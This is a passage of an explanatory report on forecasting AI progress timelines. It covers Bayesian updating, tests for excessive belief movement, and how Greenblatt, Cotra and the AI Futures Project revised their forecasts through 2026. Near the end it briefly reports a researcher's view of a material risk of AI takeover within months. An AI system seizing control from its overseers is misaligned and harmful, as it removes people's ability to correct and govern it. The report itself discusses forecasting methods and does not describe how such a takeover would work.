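A cautious forecaster can roughly halve the strength of the evidence by taking the square roots of 0.315 and 0.841 before applying the rule. The fast world then keeps a weight of 53% instead of 41%, and the new median is a little over three years away. If one of the two worlds is right, this caution slows the forecaster's learning. The forecaster can also reserve some weight for "none of these", as Cotra did with 10% in the biological anchors report.

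### When the milestone arrives early

An early arrival shifts weight toward the fast world. If the milestone had arrived after six months, the fast world's weight would have risen from 65% to about 91%. The arrival would settle the forecast for this milestone, but the forecaster should expect later milestones that depend on the same methods to come sooner.

Before recalculating, the forecaster has to work out whether the error lies in an input, the model itself or the choice of milestone, because each needs a different correction.

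A wrong input is the easiest error to fix. The invented 40-hour guess from March 2025 implied 2.1 doublings of the time horizon a year. By February 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 put the actual rate at 3.9 a year, with a 95% range of roughly 2.6 to 6.6. Switching to 3.9 would treat one noisy measurement as certain. If the forecaster was about as unsure of the original guess as of the measurement, they should average the two, which gives about 3 doublings a year. That moves the milestone's predicted date from September 2027 to December 2026, while a rate of 3.9 would move it to July 2026.

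Correcting a model's inputs won't help for long if the model itself is wrong. Suppose a forecaster assumes a constant doubling time when it is actually getting shorter. They measure seven months, then five, then three and a half, and correct the input each time, but each new forecast still predicts progress that is too slow. They need a formula that lets the doubling time change, or a second model weighted alongside the first. They also need a wider range while they are unsure which model is right.

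One way to tell a wrong input from a wrong model is to run the model with the corrected input and see whether it would have predicted the past few years. If no plausible value fits both the early and the late measurements, the model is at fault. It may also be at fault if something happens to which the model gave a probability near zero. This is why AI Futures Project mostly blamed its model after METR's findings at Anthropic.

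Sometimes the inputs and the model were fine, but the milestone was a poor measure of what the forecaster cared about. By METR's measure, AI has probably passed the 40-hour milestone, yet in October 2026 OpenAI's agents still failed most research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. A forecaster who chose the milestone as a sign that AI could soon replace engineers should still count the guess as correct, because AI met the criteria. But they shouldn't move up their date for replacing engineers by however much the milestone came early. They need a new milestone that is closer to engineers' actual work, with its own date and probability.

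If the forecaster scores the old milestone as it was worded before revising it, readers can see both that the guess came true and that it mattered less than expected. Nobody could check the forecast if the forecaster rewrote the milestone instead, for example by announcing that "40-hour tasks" always meant messy tasks inside a company.

### One miss or many?

Even if a forecaster is perfectly calibrated, half of the milestones will arrive after their median dates, so one late or early arrival is weak evidence that anything needs fixing.

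One early arrival is only weak evidence that a forecaster is too cautious. A well-calibrated forecaster should see 50% of milestones arrive before the median date, while one who is too cautious might see 80%. If a reader starts out thinking the two are equally likely, one early arrival lowers the chance that the forecaster is well calibrated only from 50% to 38%, which is 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.8). After three in a row it is 20%, and after six it is below 6%.

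By then the forecaster should move all their open forecasts to earlier dates, including those with no news yet. The six misses show a habit of guessing too late, which probably affected the other forecasts too.

This calculation treats the misses as independent. Misses that share a cause, such as the five milestones that ChatGPT met, are much weaker evidence. Early arrivals also become known before late ones, so a fair count includes only milestones whose median dates have passed.

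A single miss is a reason to look for a mistake only if the forecaster was nearly certain, for example if they gave the event a 95% chance.

### Revisions you can see coming

Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. A company will release a new model next month, and the forecaster thinks it is equally likely to impress or disappoint. They plan to move to 60% if it impresses and 30% if it disappoints. The average of those two numbers is 45%, so the forecaster should give 45% today, because they already have the information that justifies it.

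The general rule is that today's probability has to equal the average of the possible future ones, weighted by how likely each is:

P(milestone) = P(good news) × P(milestone, given good news) + P(bad news) × P(milestone, given bad news)

A forecast should already reflect any revision the forecaster expects to make, a principle that writers on forecasting call conservation of expected evidence. Someone who has moved their predicted arrival date earlier every year, and expects to do so again, should therefore make next year's revision now.

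A forecaster can revise a guess in the same direction several times without breaking the rule. Sarma and colleagues note that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all shifted towards earlier dates for AGI, and they treat this agreement as stronger evidence than any one method would give. But the forecasters may have had several surprises of the same kind. Past shifts are a reason to move further only if they show that forecasters habitually react too little, and like any run of misses, they count for less if they had a common cause.

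Some forecasts also drift in a predictable direction when nothing is wrong. Take the exponential forecast again, with a 50% chance of arrival by 1 July 2029. After one quiet month, less time is left and the chance falls to 48.8%. The forecaster knows in advance that this will very probably happen, since a quiet month has a 97.7% chance. But there is a 2.3% chance that the milestone arrives and the probability jumps to 100%. The average is

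0.977 × 48.8% + 0.023 × 100% = 50%

so the forecaster has nothing to correct. Frequent small moves down balance a rare large move up.

The median date drifts too. In the exponential case, it moves one month later for each month that passes without an arrival. So the rule doesn't work for median dates, and forecasters who want to check themselves should use the probability of arrival by a fixed deadline.

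The rule is also useful for planning revisions. Sarma and colleagues recommend that decision-makers set concrete triggers for reassessing their plans. For example, they should question any plan that assumes a long timeline once AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or once AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research. Ryan Greenblatt's plan to raise the 6% forecast for powerful AI to about 15%, if progress was fast enough by June 2026, was a trigger of this kind. Suppose Greenblatt thought this had a 20% chance of happening. Then

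6% = 0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 3.75%

so if June passed without it, the forecast should have fallen to just under 4%. It is easy to announce what would raise a probability and forget that its absence has to lower it.

### How much movement is too much?

Conservation of expected evidence also limits how much a forecaster should change their mind. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) turns this limit into a test that an outsider can apply without knowing what evidence the forecaster saw.

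A forecast's movement can be measured by squaring each change in the probability and adding up the squares. Its uncertainty can be measured as p(1 − p), where p is the current probability. Uncertainty is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. If a forecaster updates correctly, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. Uncertainty is zero once the question has been answered, so the total movement should on average equal the p(1 − p) of the first forecast.

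They illustrate this with two coin tosses. The chance of two heads starts at 25%, so the movement should average 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.1875. If the first coin lands tails, the chance drops to 0% and stays there, for a movement of 0.25² = 0.0625. If it lands heads, the chance rises to 50% and then goes to either 100% or 0%, for a movement of 0.25² + 0.5² = 0.3125. Each case happens half the time, so the average is 0.1875.

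Now suppose two forecasters both start by giving an AI milestone a 50% chance of arriving by a deadline, and it does arrive.

| | Forecasts | Movement | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 50%, 60%, 65%, 75%, 90%, 100% | 0.055 | 0.25 |
| Restless | 50%, 80%, 40%, 75%, 35%, 70%, 100% | 0.745 | 0.25 |

The restless forecaster moved three times as much as expected, perhaps by treating each new model as a breakthrough and each disappointing one as a sign that progress had stalled. One question isn't enough to rule out bad luck. Augenblick and Rabin proved that for a question starting at 50%, someone who updates correctly will exceed a movement of about 2.07 less than 5% of the time, and they think the true cutoff is nearer 1.31. For the ordinary statistical version of their test, they recommend a total movement of at least 3 across all questions, which takes about a dozen questions starting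 at 50%. If the restless forecaster moved three times as much as expected on all twelve, bad luck would be a poor explanation.

The steady forecaster moved much less than expected, but a single question can never show that someone moves too little. If a milestone could arrive in any month but never does, a reasonable forecast will fall in many tiny steps, and the squares of those steps add up to almost nothing.

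Most people who publish AI timelines give a date instead of a probability for a fixed deadline, and the test doesn't work on dates alone. Augenblick and Rabin show that any series of changes in an expected value could be reasonable if the possible outcomes are spread widely enough. If someone's average date jumps from 2030 to 2045 and back, a reader can't call that excessive without knowing how wide the forecaster's range was. The test can also miss serious mistakes, because a forecaster who ignores half the evidence will pass if they handle the other half correctly.

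When Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 volunteers in a geopolitical forecasting tournament, they found that the forecasts moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. This excess movement was partly a personal trait. Among people who made an above-average number of forecasts, excess movement in the first half of a year correlated at 0.71 with excess movement in the second half. Prices on a large sports betting market moved only about 5% too much.

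### "Only the timing was off"

Other forecasters barely revise their guesses. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years collecting experts' predictions about politics and economics. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that many experts whose predictions failed defended the theory behind them instead of revising it. Here are Tetlock's main types of defence, with invented examples about AI.

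| Defence | Example |
|---|---|
| The conditions weren't met | "I was assuming the companies would train at full speed." |
| Something unforeseeable interfered | "Nobody could have predicted the war." |
| It almost happened | "They had the model but decided not to release it." |
| Only the timing was off | "It's still coming, just a bit later." |
| Nobody can predict such things | "AI is too chaotic to forecast." |
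| It was the right mistake to make | "Better to warn people too early than too late." |
| Unlikely things sometimes happen | "I only said 70%." |

Any of these defences can be true. A forecaster who said 70% should expect to be wrong three times in ten, and an agreement to stop training would void a forecast that was conditional on there being no such agreement. But the experts used the defences selectively. Those whose predictions had failed found them much more convincing than those whose predictions had come true, although a correct prediction can also result from luck or a near miss.

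"Only the timing was off" is an especially weak defence of an AI timeline, because the timing is what the forecaster predicted. The defence is acceptable to the extent that the original distribution allowed for a delay, which readers can check if the forecaster published a 75th or 90th percentile. Sceptics can use the same defence when a milestone arrives decades before they expected, by pointing out that they never called it impossible.

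Tetlock also measured how much experts changed their minds when events surprised them. Before the events, he had asked them how likely each outcome would be if their own view of the situation was right, and how likely if a rival view was. From these answers he calculated how much confidence they should lose after a surprise. Foxes, his name for experts who draw on many small ideas and distrust grand theories, lowered their confidence about 59% as much as they should have. Hedgehogs, who apply one big idea to everything, lowered theirs 19% as much as they should have, and in some of the exercises their confidence changed in the wrong direction.

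In the example of the two worlds above, 2.5 quiet years should lower the fast world's probability from 65% to 41%. A typical fox would lower it only to 51%, and a typical hedgehog only to 60%.

### Small, frequent updates

The volunteers in the tournament revised their forecasts too much, while Tetlock's surprised experts revised theirs too little. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) offer a possible explanation in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*. They found that people overreacted to weak evidence and underreacted to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. Someone with the same tendency who follows AI news would revise a timeline too much after each impressive demonstration, and too little after a major milestone arrived years early.

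The best evidence on how good forecasters revise their guesses comes from the same tournament. In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) studied 515 people who forecast 481 questions without seeing each other's answers, and grouped them by how often they changed their forecasts and how far they moved each time. Those who made small, frequent changes had an average Brier score of about 0.15 on the scale used earlier in the report (lower is better), compared with about 0.22 for those who made large, infrequent changes.

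The average person in the study made one forecast and one revision per question, changing the estimate by 20 percentage points. Superforecasters made about five forecasts per question and changed their estimates by 11 points at a time. Resubmitting the same number was associated with slightly worse accuracy.

This doesn't mean that a forecaster can improve by shrinking every revision. Atanasov and colleagues recalculated people's final forecasts with each change made smaller, and the scores got worse by up to 4%. Changes 20% to 30% larger would have improved the scores, but only by 0.3%. People who made small changes did well mainly because their first forecasts were already good, so they had less to correct. People who made frequent revisions started out no better than anyone else and became more accurate as the question went on, probably because they kept reading the news.

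About an hour of training taught people to start from how often similar events had happened before, combine several sources, and update when they learned something new. It improved their accuracy by roughly 8% to 10%. Trained forecasters also changed their forecasts by 12% less, although the training didn't include advice to do so.

The typical question in the study lasted less than three months, and the relevant news came gradually in small pieces. Atanasov and colleagues warn that their results may not hold where evidence comes in a few large pieces, as it does in drug trials. Evidence about AI timelines comes in both forms. Monthly benchmark results probably justify changing a forecast by a few percentage points at most. But METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic, though uncertain, gave anyone who had thought such a speed-up very unlikely a reason to make a large change at once.

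## How have forecasters revised their guesses in practice?

Ryan Greenblatt, Ajeya Cotra and the AI Futures Project publish dated revisions and give reasons for them, so a reader can compare each revision with what people knew at the time. In 2026, all three moved their forecasts earlier, though Greenblatt and the AI Futures Project had moved theirs later the year before.

### Greenblatt goes from 25% to 15% and back

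At the start of 2025, Greenblatt gave a 25% chance that AI would be able to fully automate AI research by the start of 2029, and about a 50% chance by the start of 2033. That August, in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt cut the first figure to about 15% and the second to 45%.

Greenblatt had thought 2025 might bring very fast progress, because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding it for success) and starting much larger training runs. In that case, the 50% time horizon might have reached 8 hours by August, but GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes. The horizon had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with every 185 days in 2024. Even this modest acceleration might have come from a single jump when OpenAI released o3.

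Full automation by 2029 now looked hard to achieve. It probably required an 80% time horizon of one month by the start of 2028. To reach that, the time horizon would have to double every 96 days, which Greenblatt gave a 25% chance. AI would then have to automate research engineering, which Greenblatt expected to take about two more years, and after that the rest of AI research.

One reader asked whether this was too much to conclude from one model, since OpenAI might have designed GPT-5 to be cheap to run instead of as capable as possible. Later results gave this doubt some support. Greenblatt expected the horizon to double about every 170 days from then on. Starting from the 3 hours that METR estimated for GPT-5 on its newer task suite, the horizon would reach about 6 hours by February 2026. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 that month was 12 hours, although the bottom of its range, 5.3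 hours, would have fitted the forecast.

In April 2026, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt raised the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%. The figure depends on the definition. Greenblatt gave a 30% chance that a company would be better off dismissing everyone who works on AI research than going back to the AI of 2020, and perhaps a 26% chance that dismissing them would slow progress by only about 5%. The second condition is stricter and closer to what Greenblatt had forecast before.

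So the forecast gave the same probability for the same deadline as it had at first. But the deadline was four years away in January 2025 and less than three years away by April 2026, so giving it the same probability meant expecting faster progress.

The largest surprise was how well AIs did on long software tasks that need no new ideas and that they can easily check themselves. An AI can write a set of tests, run its program against them and keep fixing what fails, so an occasional bad decision does little harm. Greenblatt gave AIs two projects that would each take a person between 3 and 30 years, and they completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. Greenblatt had expected the 50% time horizon on such tasks to be about 4 times as long as on METR's suite, but revised that estimate to 20 times, and possibly more than 100.

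Most AI research isn't like this, because experiments are expensive and someone has to judge which ones are worth running. When Greenblatt set the AIs a research problem, they made between a few days' and a little over a week's worth of progress, mostly by adjusting details. Their judgement about which experiments to run seemed to be improving much more slowly than their other skills. This is one reason Greenblatt's median for the looser of the two definitions was still early 2031.

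Greenblatt admitted that these guesses were unstable and had moved toward later dates in the previous week. Greenblatt still gave figures such as 26%, reasoning that rounding them to the nearest 5% or 10% would probably make them slightly worse.

### A revision announced in advance

That same month, Greenblatt described evidence that would shorten these timelines much further. Anthropic had published a staff survey suggesting that Claude Mythos Preview made employees four times as productive. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt doubted this and guessed that the true figure was about 1.55 times. If AI really helped as much as making everyone work four times as fast, Greenblatt's median for the Automated Coder would move from four years away to about 1.3, and the median for AI research, on the looser definition, from five years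 away to about 2.5.

Greenblatt also gave a rough formula for how faster staff affect the pace of AI progress:

speed-up of AI progress = ⅔ × L^0.55 + ⅓

Here L is how many times faster the staff work. The formula assumes that two thirds of progress comes from better methods and one third from larger training runs, which faster staff don't affect. The exponent is below 1 because experiments also need computing power. An L of 1.55 makes progress 1.18 times as fast, and an L of 4 makes it about 1.75 times as fast.

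In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's findings that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7. In Greenblatt's formula, that corresponds to an L of about 3.7, so the condition for a large revision had very nearly been met. Anyone who accepts both the formula and the 1.7 estimate should expect the Automated Coder around early 2028 and the AI research milestone in the first half of 2029. But the low end of METR's range gives a speedup of only about 1.2, roughly what Greenblatt expected in April.

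### Cotra's forecast lasts seven weeks

On 14 January 2026, Cotra used her blog, Planned Obsolescence, to forecast the longest 50% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. The record at the time was about 5 hours. On 5 March she wrote that the true figure would probably pass 100 hours, if anyone could measure it.

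In between, METR had published its estimate for Opus 4.6, a time horizon of 12 hours. Only one more doubling would bring the horizon to her median, and ten months remained.

Cotra then worked out what she should have predicted in January. She started from 5 hours and extended three trends to the end of 2026.

| Trend | Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 212 days | 16 hours |
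| From 2024 | 118 days | 43 hours |
| 2025 only | 3.5 months | 54 hours |

Cotra had based her forecast on a rule of thumb of two doublings a year, which gives 20 hours, and added a little in case the recent trend was faster. She now thinks her median and especially her 80th percentile were too low even for what she believed in January, because she took the 118-day trend quite seriously but mostly ignored the pace of 2025 when forecasting. She had also counted from January, although the model with the 5-hour horizon came out on 24 November. Counting from the release date raises the three results to about 19, 53 and 68 hours.

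None of these reaches 100 hours, so part of her revision came from new evidence. Starting from 12 hours in early February and doubling every 3.5 months gives about 100 hours by the end of December. Her revision from 24 hours to 100 is roughly two doublings. About one and a half of them correct the choice of trend and starting date, which she could have done in January, and only the remaining half comes from Opus 4.6.

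She suggests forecasting the next year from the trend over the previous year instead of the previous seven. That would have worked here, but a single year contains few record-setting models, so its trend is noisy. Greenblatt measured 2025's doubling time as 135 days in August, and by the end of the year it was about 107 days. A forecaster could extend both the long and the short trend and use the gap between them to set the width of the range.

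Cotra's forecast for the full automation of AI research barely moved. In January she gave it a 10% chance of happening by the end of 2026. Other forecasters, including some who usually expect faster progress than she does, told her that was a bit high. In March she wrote that 10% seemed about right again. She still thought AIs lacked the necessary judgement and creativity, but she no longer knew of a solid trend that ruled out full automation by the end of the year. Her two forecasts could move so differently because she doesn't treat long software tasks as a close substitute for research. According to Greenblatt, her median for a similar milestone in AI research was early 2030.

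### The AI Futures Project's dates get later

The table shows the medians that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland gave for two milestones. AGI here means an AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AGI dates for April 2026 are approximate because the group said only that they had moved earlier by about a year and a half.

| Forecast made | AGI, Kokotajlo | AGI, Lifland | Automated Coder, Kokotajlo | Automated Coder, Lifland |
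|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | – | – |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2033 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | – | – | November 2027 | January 2030 |

According to AI Futures Project, Lifland's median forecast for AGI was 2060 in 2021, when Lifland deliberately discounted the views of people working on AI safety as biased toward early dates. It moved to 2050 in 2022, after AI did far better than Lifland expected on two benchmarks, and reached 2031 by April 2025.

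Forecasts then began to move later. In July 2025, Lifland moved his to 2033, partly because of errors in the group's model and partly because of METR's trial in which AI slowed developers down. In November, he moved it to 2035 because of early results from a new model. Kokotajlo moved his median to the end of 2029 in August, the day after he discussed timelines with Greenblatt, whose post on GPT-5 he recommended.

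The group published its new AI Futures Model at the end of December 2025. Its forecast for the full automation of coding was three to five years later than the old model's. An important reason was that the forecasters now expected AI to speed up research less in the years before it could take over coding, an assumption that had proved inaccurate eleven months after publication.

### The "delay" of January 2026

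The newspapers that reported a delay had compared Kokotajlo's old modal year with newer medians and model outputs. AI Futures Project's correction lists other errors too. Some articles implied that the forecasters had once been confident AI would arrive in 2027. Several presented the dates on the model's website as Kokotajlo's, but the site used Lifland's settings by default, which gave later dates. The group has since switched the default to Kokotajlo's settings and added a paragraph about uncertainty to the foreword of *AI 2027*.

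The story spread beyond the English-language press. In Japan, Isshiki's *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (2026) reported a delay of about four years, with automated coding forecast for May 2031 and superintelligence for July 2034. The Croatian site tportal, relaying The Independent, wrote in *AI bi mogao biti 'posljednja tehnologija koju će čovječanstvo izgraditi'* that the "doom timeline" had moved back by several years. But the article also quoted Kokotajlo as writing that the group's timelines were already longer than 2027 when it published the scenario, and had since become longer still.

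The forecasters made it easier to mistake 2027 for their prediction by putting the year in the title. When the scenario came out, Astral Codex Ten suggested reading it as roughly an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that only about one future in five would go faster, but the title doesn't convey this. Even people who follow AI closely took the year for a forecast, as the LessWrong post *my ai predictions for 2027* shows. Its author imagined gloating at Christmas 2027 about having been right. A reply from the *AI 2027* side said that the forecasters all expected later dates too, and asked for the author's own median.

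Setting a story in its most likely year is reasonable, but a newspaper reporter can hardly compare medians that the forecasters didn't display. A line on the scenario's front page giving each forecaster's median would have prevented most of the confusion.

### Two revisions toward earlier dates

By April 2026 the dates were moving earlier instead of later. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) brought the forecast date for the Automated Coder forward by about a year and a half. METR had released a larger task suite and results for several new models, which led Kokotajlo to shorten his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland to shorten his to 4.5.

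Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one year, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With a steady doubling every four months, that change alone moves the date about six months earlier, which is around a third of his revision. The one-year figure was a gut guess, whereas METR's measurements supported the shorter doubling time.

The forecasters also cited evidence from outside the benchmarks. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was earning over $2.5 billion a year by early February, nine months after its release. Some researchers at AI companies kept telling the forecasters that automated AI research would come even sooner than the group expected. Kokotajlo and colleagues gave this a little weight, reasoning that if nobody at the companies expected an Automated Coder by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt that one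 would arrive by then.

In August the group switched to coding uplift as its preferred measure and described its dates as only slightly shorter. Kokotajlo's median moved about seven months earlier, to November 2027. The ranges in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* showed a bigger change than the medians did. Kokotajlo's 90th percentile for the Automated Coder was now April 2030, only a few months after his January median. In January he had given nearly even odds that the milestone would come after early 2030, and he now gave that about a 10% chance. Lifland's range was far wider, from June 2027 to October 2070.

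### November 2026

Within days of the release of METR's report on Anthropic in early November, Lifland and colleagues all expected a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development much. They gave a 35% to 65% chance, depending on the forecaster, that AGI would arrive before 2028. In January, Kokotajlo's median for AGI had been the end of 2030.

The Superhuman AI Researcher is a different milestone from the Automated Coder in the August forecast, because a company could prefer its coding AIs to all its software engineers and still need people to decide what to research. Comparing Kokotajlo's August date for the Automated Coder, November 2027, with the new forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 misleadingly suggests that he had hardly changed his mind. He had given the Superhuman AI Researcher about a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland's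 median for it had been around 2030, according to a statement that Mowshowitz quotes, so it moved up by about three years in three months.

The forecasters used several methods to get the new date.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in Anthropic staff's estimates of their own speed-up | Mid-2028 |
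| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index speeds up software research | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the August model in which AI speeds up progress 1.7 times by November | February 2027 |

Most of these calculations use METR's estimate or Anthropic's own data, and all of them concern one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. An error in METR's estimate would affect several rows at once. The last date becomes later if the runs must also match a second estimate, that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of only 1.2 in May.

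Even Kokotajlo's version of the August model had put the chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up below 4%. Lifland and colleagues examined the model's inputs and structure to explain why, but they call their analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion.

In a typical run of the group's model that matches METR's estimate, AIs were already as good as a median researcher by September 2026 at judging which experiments are worth running. The group also infers that each additional point on the capabilities index has recently added more to AI's usefulness than earlier points did. Both findings suggest that the model had underestimated how much AI could help researchers before it could replace them. The group had made its assumption about this more cautious the previous December. METR's estimate may instead be too high. Greenblatt's trials in the spring give some reason to suspect this, since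 poor judgement was the main thing holding the AIs back.

### Should they have moved sooner?

Zvi Mowshowitz thinks most of these revisions toward earlier dates were right but came months late. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he points out that OpenAI and Anthropic had been saying publicly that AI was speeding up their research. About six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic estimated in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 that the speed-up was at least 1.5 times, while Greenblatt expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz says the report changed his view only slightly because he had already made the large revision. Checking his claim would require a dated number from before November.

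Forecasters had reasons to discount what the companies said. Leaders of AI companies have often expected milestones too early, and they benefit when investors believe them. The public evidence was also weaker than METR's. Mowshowitz accepts that anyone who looked only at released models could reasonably argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and had otherwise kept the same pace. The scores of Anthropic's unreleased models ruled that out, but most outsiders could not take those scores into account until METR's report.

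METR compared the risk report that Anthropic published in August with a private version and other internal data. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anyone who relied on the public report would therefore also have guessed too low.

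The spring revisions were reasonably quick. METR first published an estimate for Opus 4.6 on 20 February and corrected it on 3 March, and Cotra revised her forecast two days later. Greenblatt says most of the change in the April forecast happened in February. But Cotra's own arithmetic supports Mowshowitz's complaint, because most of her revision used trends METR had published before her original forecast.

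One reason to think forecasters followed the evidence is that they have revised in both directions. People who always revise toward earlier dates should suspect that they react too little, as Lifland might have between 2021 and early 2025. Since then, the AI Futures Project has lengthened its timelines after disappointing results and shortened them after surprisingly good ones. Greenblatt did the same with his probability for a fixed deadline, which went from 25% to 15% to 26%. By Augenblick and Rabin's measure, the sum of squared changes, he moved by 0.1² + 0.11², or about 0.02. That is small compared with the 0.19 that a forecast starting at 25% should move on average before the question is answered.

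These forecasters influence one another, so their revisions are not independent readings of the evidence. Greenblatt's post on GPT-5 helped change Kokotajlo's view in August 2025. A year later, Kokotajlo chose a longer doubling time for coding uplift partly out of respect for the views of Greenblatt and Lifland. According to AI Futures Project, Lifland moved from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024 at least partly because of time spent around people with shorter timelines. Listening to well-informed colleagues is sensible, but it allows one person's error to affect several published forecasts.

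### Have some now gone too far?

Mowshowitz also thinks that some forecasters overreacted in November. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, though "not so far under", and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. In *AI #194*, he writes that there has been "too much updating" and that only part of it makes up for earlier delay.

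The forecast from February 2027 in the table above gives this some support. To get it, the forecasters treated a 1.7-fold speed-up as a fact, although METR's estimate is very uncertain. Suppose METR's findings are five times as likely if the true speed-up is about 1.7 as if it is about 1.2. Someone who trusted the August model and its 4% should then have raised the probability of the larger speed-up to

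(0.04 × 5) ÷ (0.04 × 5 + 0.96 × 1) ≈ 17%

The forecasters went much further because they stopped trusting the model. They may well be right to distrust it, but then it is odd to give much weight to a date from the most extreme 4% of its runs. Their overall forecast also relies on the other methods and is later than February.

Others' reactions in November were divided. Benjamin Todd extended Anthropic's data on automation and found that Claude could be leading the company's research by the middle of 2027 and that nearly full automation was plausible by the end of the year. According to Mowshowitz, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano saw a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months". Naam drew nearly the opposite conclusion from OpenAI's and Google's records of how AI performed on real research tasks.

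These forecasters disagree partly about which evidence to trust. A Superhuman AI Researcher would have to finish messy research tasks reliably. A forecaster who moved to 2027 mainly because AI is speeding up Anthropic's researchers is therefore assuming that reliability will improve enough within about a year. Naam found that OpenAI's 80% time horizon on real work grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

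Mowshowitz expects that if 2027 ends without superintelligence, some people will say that everyone who thought it possible has been discredited. He thinks those forecasters should lose some credibility, about as much as the election forecaster Nate Silver would have lost if Hillary Clinton had won in 2016. Silver had given Donald Trump a real chance when others gave him almost none.

Suppose one forecaster gives a 60% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive by the end of 2027, a sceptic gives it 5%, and a reader trusts them equally. The reader's trust in the first forecaster should fall from 50% to about 30% if it doesn't arrive by then, and rise to about 92% if it does.
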